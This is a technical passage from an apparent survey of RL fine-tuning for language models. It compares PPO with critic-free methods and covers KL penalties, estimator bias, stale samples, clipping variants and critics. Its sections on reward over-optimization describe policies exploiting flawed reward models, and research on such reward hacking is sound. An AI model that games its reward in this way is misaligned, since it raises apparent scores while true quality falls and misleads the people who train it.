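The evidence that simpler methods match PPO's quality with less memory and time is stronger than the evidence that they exceed its quality. The studies in which PPO loses by a wide margin did not tune its critic thoroughly, and most studies that put more work into PPO did not include the simpler methods. In the two comparisons where PPO appears to have worked well, one by Hugging Face and one by Li and colleagues using ReMax, the simpler methods roughly matched its quality and used clearly less memory and time.

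For a team with a limited budget, however, PPO's best possible result may matter less than the result the team can achieve. With 27 attempts each, REINFORCE with a baseline beat PPO by about 10 points in the benchmark, and any extra attempts PPO might have needed would have used more of the budget. To support the stronger claim that critic-free methods produce better responses than PPO at its best, researchers would need to train both from the same models on the same number of responses, tune $\lambda$ and the critic, and have people judge the responses.

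## Does the penalty for leaving the starting model do the stabilizing?

Many of the preference experiments that dropped the critic or clipping kept the KL penalty to the reference model. If that penalty already works as a trust region, clipping was redundant. Some textbooks describe the penalty this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a "trust-region penalty", and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains limiting the size of each update as limiting distance from the "reference policy".

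*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that, with a suitable weight, the penalty is equivalent to a cap on the KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty therefore does limit how far the policy can move, but it measures distance from a fixed model, whereas clipping limits the distance from the rollout policy, which changes every round.

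### A fixed center and a moving one

In a toy example, the policy outputs a number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Training can change only the mean $\mu$, which starts at 0, and the reward is the number itself. The KL divergence between two such policies is half the squared distance between their means.

Suppose a trust region lets the mean move by at most 0.1 per round. If the mean rises by the full 0.1 every time, each round has a divergence of 0.005 from the previous policy, but the divergence from the starting policy after $n$ rounds is $0.005\,n^2$, which is 0.5 after 10 rounds, 50 after 100 and 1,250 after 500. This total grows without bound even though every round obeys the limit. If the steps went up or down at random, the total would average only 2.5 after 500 rounds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*,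 found that divergence from the starting policy grew roughly quadratically when they trained language models using PPO without a KL penalty, which is what steady movement in one direction would produce.

If a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ replaces the trust region, the objective becomes $\mu-\beta\mu^2/2$, which is highest at $\mu=1/\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, the mean settles at 10 however long training lasts. But the penalty doesn't limit how far the policy moves in any single round. Its gradient with respect to the mean is $\beta\mu$, which is zero at the start, so it has no effect on the first update. A jump in the mean from 10 to −10 would leave the penalty unchanged, although the KL divergence between those two policies is 200.

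The two limits also often measure divergence in opposite directions. Lambert explains that the usual penalty is largest when the policy assigns high probability to text that is unlikely under the reference model. Some trust-region calculations use the other direction, in which divergence is largest when the new policy assigns low probability to text that was likely under the old one.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, put both limits into one penalty:

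$$\beta\big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\big].$$

If the policy converges, it matches the rollout policy and the second term vanishes, leaving an ordinary penalty to the reference model with weight $\alpha\beta$. The second term therefore affects how fast the policy changes, while the penalty to the reference model determines what it converges to.

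He and colleagues tested this penalty on prompts about helpfulness. Standard PPO reached a reward of 9.07, PPO with the double penalty reached 9.58, and the double penalty without clipping reached 9.52. An automatic judge compared both new versions with standard PPO on 1,000 prompts, preferring the one with clipping on 60.4% and the one without it on 58.5%. The gap between those two rates is small enough to be chance, so clipping added little once another term limited each round's update. Part of the gain over PPO could come from a weaker pull toward the reference model, though He and colleagues also found higher rewards at the same distance from it.

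### When the reward is wrong

The KL penalty matters mainly because reward models make mistakes. In *reward over-optimization*, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Suppose the true quality in the toy example is $\mu-\mu^2/20$, which peaks at $\mu=10$ and returns to zero at $\mu=20$. The policy with the trust region reaches the peak after 100 rounds and loses the whole gain after 200. Halving the step size only delays these points to rounds 200 and 400.

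A trust region therefore doesn't correct a wrong reward, because each small step still increases that reward. Slower movement helps only if training ends before the policy has gone too far. The penalty does stop the policy, but it does so in the right place only if its weight is right. With $\beta=0.1$ the policy stops at the peak, and with $\beta=0.05$ it stops at 20, where the gain has disappeared.

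Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized a policy against the smaller models. Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Under reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

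$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the smaller reward model. This curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to the starting score at $d=e^{a/b}$, where the divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. Reward models trained on more comparisons led to better final scores and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

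They then varied the weight of the KL penalty. The weight did not change the large model's score at a given distance from the starting policy. A heavier penalty only made the policy stop sooner, which they compare to early stopping. Stopping the toy policy after 100 rounds likewise gives exactly the policy that a penalty with $\beta=0.1$ would give. The penalty also raised the smaller reward model's score at each distance without raising the large model's, which widened the gap between apparent and actual quality.

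Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. PPO still produced smooth curves, so it did not need the penalty to stay stable in that setup. They also noted that PPO's own limit on each round slows the drift from the starting policy, and that this seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty. They couldn't explain why, and warned that the penalty results might be sensitive to the training settings.

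In the PPO runs of Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, a KL penalty stabilized training by keeping the policy from exploiting the reward, which small updates can't prevent.

### What later work has changed

Over-optimization also occurs without PPO or a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the large model's score. The curve fitted well, although a quadratic in $d$ had a similar error.

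How far should a policy be allowed to move? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of preference data. In a simplified model with normally distributed true rewards, they prove that the improvement is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support any further gain. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises this limit on $K$ by only about 2.3 units.

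Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely fitted this square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern. But Aouad and colleagues picked the best of several responses or reweighted the policy's responses mathematically, rather than training with PPO. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than picking the best response, so the formula doesn't directly give a divergence limit for PPO.

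Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) question whether distance from the starting model is the right thing to limit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they argue that a policy often exploits a reward model by finding a sharp peak, where a slight change in the response changes the score a lot. They discourage such peaks by penalizing the squared length of the policy gradient. In preference training, GPT-based judges preferred the resulting policies to those trained with a KL penalty. Their theory assumes continuous actions, so only the experiments support using the method on language models. They took one gradient step per batch, so clipping couldn't have contributed to the results.

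Ackermann and colleagues also got better results by periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, use a similar reset and say it creates "a practical KL trust region". That description fits because each reset moves the center of the region to the current policy. However, the penalty then no longer bounds the policy's total drift from the starting model.

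With verifiable rewards, some developers have dropped the penalty. The *Wasserstein* paper cites two successful reasoning runs without it, one using PPO and the other a variant of GRPO. A program that checks answers gives the model fewer reward errors to exploit, and long training may need to move the model far from its starting point.

### Training with the penalty set to zero

Çağatan and colleagues ran one of the few tests of both limits in preference training. They compared clipping with a quadratic penalty on the probability ratio, and repeated both runs without the KL penalty to the reference model. The table gives scores in percent, and the average covers the same six benchmarks as before.

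| Limit on each round | KL penalty | Six-benchmark average | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 60.3 | 76.2 | 59.6 |
| Clipping | Yes | 53.1 | 81.3 | 47.0 |
| Clipping | No | 50.5 | 68.3 | 44.1 |
| Quadratic | Yes | 57.7 | 79.7 | 55.6 |
| Quadratic | No | 57.2 | 78.9 | 54.2 |

Removing the KL penalty lowered the average benchmark score by 2.6 points with clipping and by 0.5 with the quadratic limit. Most of the drop with clipping came from arithmetic, where GSM8K fell by 13 points, while no other benchmark in the average fell by more than 2.7. Switching from clipping to the quadratic limit raised the average by 4.6 points with the KL penalty and by 6.7 without it. The quadratic limit alone preserved more ability than clipping and the KL penalty together.

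In this setup, the choice of update limit mattered more than the KL penalty, which helped mainly with clipping. Policies trained without the KL penalty still worked as chatbots. Removing it changed the Arena-Hard score from 21.8 to 22.1 with clipping and from 20.1 to 22.5 with the quadratic limit.

But the KL penalty, with its weight of 0.0001, was very weak to begin with. Even a divergence of 100 would cost only 0.01 points of reward. The ideal policy under a KL penalty, which Liu, Shi and Sun derive, is

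$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.05$, scoring 0.1 higher than another response multiplies a response's relative odds by $e^2$, or about 7. With $\beta=0.0001$, the factor is $e^{1000}$. A penalty this weak hardly changes the policy that training would eventually reach, so the length of training and the size of the updates must have determined how far these policies moved from the starting model.

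We therefore can't conclude from these runs that a penalty of ordinary strength is unnecessary. Removing such a small penalty lowered the GSM8K score by a surprising 13 points, but some of that drop may be random variation, because the scores are reported without their spread across repeated runs. Çağatan and colleagues plotted the divergence between consecutive policies but not the total divergence from the starting model, so we can't tell whether the quadratic limit preserved abilities only by keeping the policy closer to the starting model.

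### Why some penalties push the wrong way

So far the penalty has been an exact quantity, but in practice training has to estimate it from sampled tokens. Write $\ell$ for the logarithm of the policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the reference model's. Three estimators are common:

$$k_1=\ell,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\ell^2,\qquad k_3=e^{-\ell}-1+\ell .$$

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average to the true KL divergence, and $k_3$ is less noisy. But an estimate with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the weights changes both the estimate for each token and how often the policy samples that token. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the change in sampling, while adding it to the loss and differentiating captures only the change in the estimate.

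Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens, A and B, and gives B a probability of 0.8, while the reference model gives each 0.5. For the one-weight policy from earlier, the correct gradient of the divergence is 0.22. The table shows the average gradient each method gives, and what happened when Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics.

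| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | 0.22 | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| $k_2$ | Loss | 0.22 | Not tested |
| $k_3$ | Reward | −0.08 | Collapsed |
| $k_3$ | Loss | 0.30 | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the penalty adds noise but no average pull toward the reference model. With $k_3$ in the reward, the gradient has the wrong sign in this example, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference model. Because $k_3$ is never negative, it penalizes token A even though A has become too rare. The penalty is 0.58 for A and only 0.10 for B, which makes A rarer still. By contrast, $k_1$ is −0.92 for A, which acts as a bonus and helps make A more common again.

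GRPO usually includes $k_3$ in the loss. Its gradient there is that of the KL divergence with the policy and reference model swapped, which still pulls the policy toward the reference model. Shah and colleagues found this stable but less accurate than putting $k_1$ in the reward. For the Qwen model with a penalty weight of 0.05, $k_1$ in the reward gave relative improvements of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. PPO in RLHF traditionally puts the penalty in the reward, so the classic preference experiments avoided the problem.

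Zhang and colleagues trace GRPO's error to a missing probability ratio. The samples come from the rollout policy, so each $k_3$ term should be multiplied by the ratio $\rho_t$. The ratio matters even on the first step, when it always equals one, because its gradient accounts for how changing the policy changes the sampling probabilities. In the example, including the ratio adds −0.08 to 0.30, giving the correct 0.22. Their corrected methods beat GRPO on competition mathematics, but they also changed the clipping range, the choice of prompts and the reference model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the correction's effect.

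Two papers favor the gradient of $k_2$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that $k_2$ gives the correct gradient for each token even though its average value is wrong. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the gradient of $k_2$ with the value of $k_3$, but notes that the gradient becomes biased on samples from an older policy. Even on fresh samples, a $k_2$ term in the loss omits the effect of an early token on the penalties for later tokens, whereas using $k_1$ in the reward includes that effect.

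A wrongly placed penalty can even work against the trust region, as may have happened in the critic-free runs of Rane and colleagues. When $k_1$ is in the loss, its gradient averages to zero only on samples from the current policy. On samples from the rollout policy, it pushes the current policy away from the rollout policy.

A well-placed KL penalty can partly replace a trust region. Shah and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles using samples generated several updates earlier. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, but a penalty with a weight of just 0.005 stabilized it, with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. Penalizing distance from a fixed model probably helps here by slowing the policy's changes, which keeps old samples closer to what the policy would now generate.

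## When does training on older samples make a trust region necessary?

In Ahmadian and colleagues' preference runs, the policy trained on responses it had generated at most one update earlier, and removing clipping did no harm. Many newer systems train on older samples, or on samples from a slightly different policy, which leaves a larger gap between policies for a trust region to limit. Most experiments on this question use mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, and only a few use a learned reward model.

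### Where off-policy samples come from

The oldest source of off-policy data is taking several gradient steps on one batch, either by splitting it into minibatches or by going through it more than once. Splitting uses each response once, but each extra pass pushes the policy in the same directions again.

Samples also become outdated when generation runs in parallel with training. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, found that a specialized program generated text from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times faster than a standard training library. It therefore makes sense to give generation its own GPUs, but these would sit idle during training if they always waited for the newest weights. An asynchronous system keeps them generating, so the policy trains on responses from an earlier version of itself. Lambert adds that without this arrangement, one very long answer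 can hold up a whole batch, a common problem with reasoning models.

Group baselines can make the delay worse. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO can't update the policy until every response in a group is complete, and the finished ones grow older in the meantime. Replacing the critic with a group baseline can therefore increase the need for a trust region. Parallel generation doesn't have to produce old samples, however. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline that runs generation and training at the same time but keeps the data strictly on-policy.

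The third source, the mismatch between the generation and training programs, comes from rounding and small differences in implementation, so it affects even fresh samples. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, are especially prone to this mismatch because the two programs may route the same token to different subnetworks.

In many systems, the probability ratio used for clipping leaves out this mismatch. After generation, these systems recompute the probability of every sampled token with the training program and use the result as the ratio's denominator. Suppose the generation program gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the training program gives it 0.20 with the same weights. The recomputed ratio is 0.20/0.20 = 1, as if the policy were unchanged, so clipping has no effect. Measured against the policy that produced the token, the ratio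 is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67.

### A stability test on solvable problems

Qi and colleagues tested whether a trust region is still necessary when the learning rate is as low as one millionth, as is common for language models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it was known to be able to solve, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach 100% accuracy on them. Each round used 64 problems with eight responses each and took four gradient steps.

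All the methods used a group baseline and multiplied each token's gradient by an importance weight, which is the token's current probability under the training program divided by its original probability under the generation program. The methods differed in whether they capped this weight and which tokens they dropped from the gradient.

| Tokens dropped | Probabilities used for the limit | Result |
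|---|---|---|
| None | | Collapsed |
| None, with weights capped at 3 | | Collapsed sooner |
| Those outside PPO's clipping range | Recomputed | Collapsed |
| The same, with weights capped at 3 | Recomputed | Collapsed sooner |
| Those past a limit on absolute probability or KL divergence | Original | Stable, near-perfect reward |
| Those past the KL limit | Recomputed | Collapsed |
| Penalized tokens that had fallen by at least 0.5 | Original | Stable |
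| Penalized tokens that had fallen by at least 0.8 | Original | Collapsed |
| Penalized tokens that had fallen by at least 0.5 | Recomputed | Collapsed |

Without a limit, the difference between the two programs' probabilities kept growing until performance collapsed. A limit based on recomputed probabilities didn't prevent this. When Qi and colleagues switched their stable KL version to recomputed probabilities and changed nothing else, it collapsed too. They conclude that a trust region must be centered on the policy that generated the data. Centering it there also reduces the computation needed for training by about 25%, because the probabilities don't have to be recomputed.

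The rule in the seventh row blocked at most about 0.5% of updates, but this was enough to keep training stable. It applied only to tokens with negative advantages whose probability had already dropped by at least 0.5. The share of updates it blocked rose when the reward became more erratic.

A token can lose 0.5 of probability only if it started with at least that much, so all of these tokens were ones that the model had considered likely. Qi and colleagues suggest that punishing such tokens hard damages what the model already knows. The gradient offers another clue. If a token had probability $\mu$ at generation and has probability $\pi$ now, the push on its logit is proportional to

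$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\mu}.$$

For a token that started at a probability of 0.99, this is 0.01 at first and 0.25 once the probability has fallen to 0.5. The downward push therefore becomes about 25 times stronger, so a small decline can turn into a steep one.

PPO's ordinary clipping is stricter than the rule that kept these runs from failing. A fall of 0.5 in a token's probability at least halves it, whereas clipping usually excludes a penalized token once its probability has fallen by a fifth of its original value. Clipping therefore blocks every update that this rule would block, provided it uses the generation program's probabilities.

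Using the original probabilities doesn't guarantee stability. Qi and colleagues also trained larger models on about 13,000 mathematics problems, using those probabilities for every method. GRPO with clipping still collapsed on a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, while training with their own limit remained stable in all five experiments.

The researchers deliberately made the small test demanding by using the low-precision bf16 format to expose numerical instability and allowing up to 8,000 tokens of context. The results show that a low learning rate alone doesn't guarantee stable training, but a system with more precise arithmetic or shorter responses might stay stable for longer without a limit on updates.

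### Why a low clipped fraction doesn't prove safety

Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in Ahmadian and colleagues' runs, but even a much smaller share can matter. In Qi and colleagues' test, at most 0.5% of updates were harmful enough to block, but training collapsed when they weren't blocked. A batch of 512 responses with 2,000 tokens each contains about a million tokens, so 0.5% would be about 5,000 harmful updates.

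The clipped fraction measures how many tokens reach the limit, but not how much damage they would do without it. Most of the clipped tokens may be rare ones whose probabilities barely changed in absolute terms, while a few may be common ones whose probabilities fell sharply. The fraction is also measured while clipping is restraining the policy, so it doesn't show how many tokens would pass the limit without clipping.

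A better test is to remove clipping and continue training, as Ahmadian and colleagues did for Llama on dialogue. But the run has to be long enough, because a policy can improve for a long time before it collapses, and theirs took only about 220 gradient steps.

### Using each batch many times

In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan and colleagues tested how many times training can reuse the same responses. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 math problems, with three answers to each problem and no KL penalty. They compared GRPO's clipping with their quadratic penalty on the probability ratio, using each batch up to 16 times.

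GRPO became unstable at about eight passes and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. For models without instruction tuning, MATH-500 accuracy collapsed at eight passes for the two smaller models and at 16 for the largest. The quadratic penalty stayed stable for longer, but it also failed at 16 passes for the smallest and largest of these models. It remained stable throughout with instruction-tuned models.

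Clipping was active in all the GRPO runs, so these failures show that it is not always enough, but not what would have happened without any limit. They fit the evidence from simulated robots, where ratios drifted further outside the clipping range with every additional pass.

Çağatan and colleagues then compared making repeated passes over a batch with splitting it into minibatches. Using as many as eight minibatches didn't cause a collapse by itself, but eight passes made training unstable. In both cases the last gradient step uses samples that are seven updates old, so age alone can't explain the difference. Repeated passes also keep reinforcing the same chance features of the same few hundred responses, while each minibatch contains new responses whose errors can partly cancel out.

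However, the effects of repeated passes and batch splitting add up. GRPO was stable with four passes over an undivided batch but could collapse when the researchers also split the batch. A developer who tests each setting separately could miss the instability caused by combining them.

### The learning rate sets how old is too old

A sample that is 30 updates old may still be close to what the policy would generate now if each update is tiny. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off by varying the learning rate and the number of updates between each time the generation program received the latest weights. The experiments trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics. The table shows how many updates each run completed before collapsing, which was the same for both models.

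| Updates between refreshes | Rate $10^{-6}$ | Rate $5\times10^{-7}$ | Rate $2\times10^{-7}$ | Rate $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Stability depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates between refreshes of the generation program's weights. Runs were stable when this product was at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more. In longer tests with the larger model, a product of $2.56\times10^{-6}$ was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Since Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, the product approximates how far a weight can move between refreshes.

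Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. Halving it doubled the number of updates before the collapse, so the sum of the learning rates over those updates was always $3.2\times10^{-5}$. For Qwen3-8B the sum was twice as large. A lower learning rate can make training stable or only postpone the collapse, and the two cases look alike for a while because reward rises in both. Close to the boundary, consecutive gradients began to align strongly only around the time of the collapse, so their alignment gave little warning.

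These figures are imprecise because Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest refresh and ran most configurations once. Their GRPO objective includes clipping, which evidently didn't prevent the collapses. But a poorly centered trust region may have contributed, since they used verl, one of the libraries that Qi and colleagues cite for the common practice of basing the limit on recomputed probabilities.

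Another approach is to adjust the learning rate as training goes along. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that old samples produce a few very large importance weights, so a small number of responses dominate each update. They track this with the *effective sample size*, which for weights $w_i$ is commonly calculated as

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

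If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4, so the update is nearly as noisy as one based on four responses. One method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and adds a baseline designed to minimize variance on old samples. Without a critic, it remained stable on mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks with samples up to 128 steps old. Old samples thus increase both noise and the risk of a harmful step, so variance reduction and update limits can partly substitute for each other.

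### Evidence from preference training

Noukhovitch and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on old samples in preference training. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries, using a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model to label the comparisons and judge the results. In each round, they generated enough responses from the policy for $N$ minibatches, then took one gradient step on each minibatch. They varied $N$ from 1, which is fully on-policy, to 64.

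PPO's win rate fell as $N$ rose, though $N=2$ was about as good as $N=1$. The runs for all values of $N$ followed roughly the same curve when win rate was plotted against distance from the starting model. Older samples mainly slowed the policy's progress along that curve. The researchers don't report a sudden collapse like the one in the mathematics experiments.

PPO performed best with fresh samples, but both PPO and a version of RLOO adapted to old samples lost much of their performance as the samples aged. Online DPO, which generates two responses, ranks them with the reward model and trains on the pair, was the most robust and the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N=64$.

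Online DPO has no trust region around the rollout policy and no importance weights that could become very large, but its loss does gradually weaken updates. It scales each update by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ measures how much more the policy favors the better response than the reference model does, in log-probability. With $\beta=0.1$, as in these runs, this factor falls from 0.5 at $\Delta=0$ to 0.12 at $\Delta=20$. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the direct contrast between a good and a bad response explains the robustness, because imitating the better of two responses was less robust. Whichever explanation is right, preference training on old samples can succeed without a PPO-style trust region, although this required changing the loss, not just removing clipping.

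Larger policies also tolerated old samples better when trained with online DPO. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even $N=64$ came close to the best result. Making the reward model larger didn't help in the same way.

In practice, samples that are one update old seem to be safe. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot with online DPO, once synchronously, on fresh samples, and once asynchronously, on samples one update old. With GPT-4o as the judge, each version won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written responses, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. On grade-school arithmetic with verifiable rewards, a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% accuracy asynchronously and 52.2% synchronously. The open-source Tülu 3 project also trained on samples one update old.

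With the two smaller models, reusing responses for two or three updates per minibatch produced a higher win rate from the same number of samples. But with this reuse, policies of all sizes moved further from the starting model to reach a given win rate, which raises the risk of over-optimization.

The stability boundary that Song and colleagues found in mathematics runs does not seem to hold at the same numerical value in other settings. Ahmadian and colleagues took two steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The product of the two, $2\times10^{-6}$, is within the range that was stable for the Llama models. In Noukhovitch and colleagues' PPO runs at $N=2$, however, the product started at $6\times10^{-6}$. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports successful summarization runs with four steps per batch and a product of $1.2\times10^{-5}$. These last two products are well above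 the values at which the mathematics runs collapsed.

Several differences could explain this tolerance. The summaries in Noukhovitch and colleagues' runs were at most 128 tokens long, and the possible error from old samples grows quickly with length. These PPO runs also had a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05, which slows the policy's drift. The models, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules differed too.

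But the causes of the mismatch don't depend on where the reward comes from. Rounding errors affected Hugging Face's RLOO runs on summaries, and a chatbot that writes long answers may face a similar problem to a mathematics model. Preference training with long responses, heavy reuse of each batch and little or no KL penalty should therefore be treated as more like the mathematics experiments than Ahmadian and colleagues' runs.

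### Alternatives to clipping each token

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) clips whole responses, using the geometric mean of each response's token probability ratios. Taking the mean instead of the product prevents the problem that Hugging Face had with whole-response ratios. If rounding changes each token's ratio by about 5% at random, the mean over 50 tokens varies by only about 0.7%. But averaging also makes large changes in single tokens hard to detect. If only one token's ratio in a 1,000-token response changes, falling from 0.99 to 0.40, the mean changes by less than 0.1%. GSPO therefore needs a much narrower clipping range than PPO, and it can't single out the few harmful tokens that Qi and colleagues identified.

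The developer MiniMax introduced CISPO with its M1 model because clipping discards rare but useful tokens. CISPO keeps every token in the gradient and only caps the importance weight. When Qi and colleagues listed the tokens that clipping removed most often when training a mathematics model, they found many numbers and symbols, along with words that organize an argument, such as "Wait", "Thus" and "Since". However, CISPO's cap limits how much one sample counts in an update, but doesn't limit how far the policy can move. A penalized token that has already lost most of its probability has a small weight, so the cap never affects it and training keeps lowering its probability. In the test on 1,460 problems, the capped method collapsed sooner than the uncapped one. Qi and colleagues suspect that the cap weakens the signal from rare tokens, whose weights vary the most.

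Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, enforce a KL limit at every token by projection. If the new distribution $\tilde\pi$ is too far from the old one, they replace it in the objective with the closest distribution inside the limit, which has the form

$$\pi(v)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(v)^{\eta/(\eta+1)}\;\tilde\pi(v)^{1/(\eta+1)}.$$

The number $\eta$ is just large enough to satisfy the limit. If the old probabilities of two tokens were 0.5 and 0.5, the new ones are 0.9 and 0.1, and $\eta=1$, the projection gives 0.75 and 0.25. Unlike clipping, the projection still provides a gradient for tokens at the limit, and an additional term pulls the model toward the projected distribution. Storing full distributions would take too much memory, but 5 to 10 tokens usually hold more than 99.99% of the probability, so the method can ignore the rest. Compared with clipping, the method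 raised success rates by about 3 to 10 percentage points on mathematics and 7 to 18 on code, all with verifiable rewards. The gains appeared with GRPO, GSPO and PPO, so they did not depend on whether a critic supplied the advantages.

Other researchers keep a per-token rule but adapt it to the token's probability. Li and colleagues calculate the widest clipping range that a given KL limit allows. With a limit of 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.08 could rise to about 0.25, compared with 0.096 under ordinary clipping. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the quadratic penalty depend on the absolute change in probability. For the rare token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the original penalty with $\varepsilon=0.2$ reverses the update and makes it 494 times as strong as it would be without a penalty. The revised penalty with a limit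 of 0.2 keeps the update's direction and 95% of its strength. In their mathematical comparison, the original penalty is therefore biased against rare tokens in the same way as clipping, but to an extreme degree.

### When importance weights might be enough

If every sample is fresh and the two programs agree exactly, all the importance weights equal one and a per-token limit has no effect. A trust region should therefore matter less as training approaches these conditions. This fits the results of Ahmadian and colleagues, who succeeded without clipping or importance weights, and of Chen and colleagues, some of whose mathematics runs succeeded without clipping.

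In Qi and colleagues' larger experiments, training with capped importance weights and no limit on the policy collapsed suddenly on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which selects among subnetworks. On an 8-billion-parameter model without such subnetworks, performance declined more gradually on one of two competition tests. The sudden collapse occurred when the training program could select different subnetworks from those used in generation. Developers can prevent this by recording the selections made during generation and repeating them in training. They can also use more precise arithmetic or make the training and generation programs perform the same calculations. Qi and colleagues consider these remedies promising but note that matching the programs often ties developers to particular software or models.

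Old samples can also be useful with a suitable objective. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code with fewer samples. This isn't evidence that importance weights alone make old samples safe to train on.

The case for relying on importance weights is therefore strongest when runs are short, each batch gets few gradient steps, and the programs are closely matched. It is weaker for long runs, because the mismatch in Qi and colleagues' test grew during training, so data that are nearly fresh at the start of a run may be less so later.

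### What developers have kept

Li and colleagues describe clipping as the default for reinforcement learning on language models and note a shift toward methods without a critic. Three prominent recipes from 2025 fit this description to different degrees. All come from work on reasoning models, which relies heavily on verifiable rewards.

| Model | Algorithm | Critic | Limit on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
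| DeepSeek-R1 | GRPO | No | Clipping of each token's ratio |
| Qwen3 | GSPO | No | Clipping of the whole response's average ratio |
| MiniMax-M1 | CISPO | No | A cap on each token's weight, with no token dropped |

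## When does a learned critic earn its cost?

DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and MiniMax-M1 were trained without a critic, and on short responses critic-free methods have matched PPO with less compute. But unlike a per-prompt baseline, a critic can assign different credit to tokens in the same response and evaluate a response without others to compare it with. Both abilities matter more when responses are long and take a lot of compute to generate.

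### What a critic could add

Suppose a model solves a certain problem 80% of the time. In one attempt, the first two steps are fine, a mistake in the third cuts the chance of success to 10%, and the attempt fails. With a baseline of 0.8, a critic-free method gives every token an advantage of −0.8, so training discourages the two good steps as much as the mistake. A perfect critic with $\lambda=0$ gives the first two steps an advantage of zero and the third −0.7, and the remaining −0.1 is spread over the later tokens. With $\lambda=1$, the same critic gives −0.8 to the first three steps and −0.1 to the rest, so training discourages the later tokens much less but still discourages the two good steps as much as the mistake.

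A critic can also learn from a single response. If four attempts at a hard problem all fail, the leave-one-out advantages are all zero, whereas a critic that predicts a reward of 0.1 gives each attempt an advantage of −0.1. Some tasks don't allow repeated attempts. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* notes that a model acting in a live environment often gets only one try per prompt.

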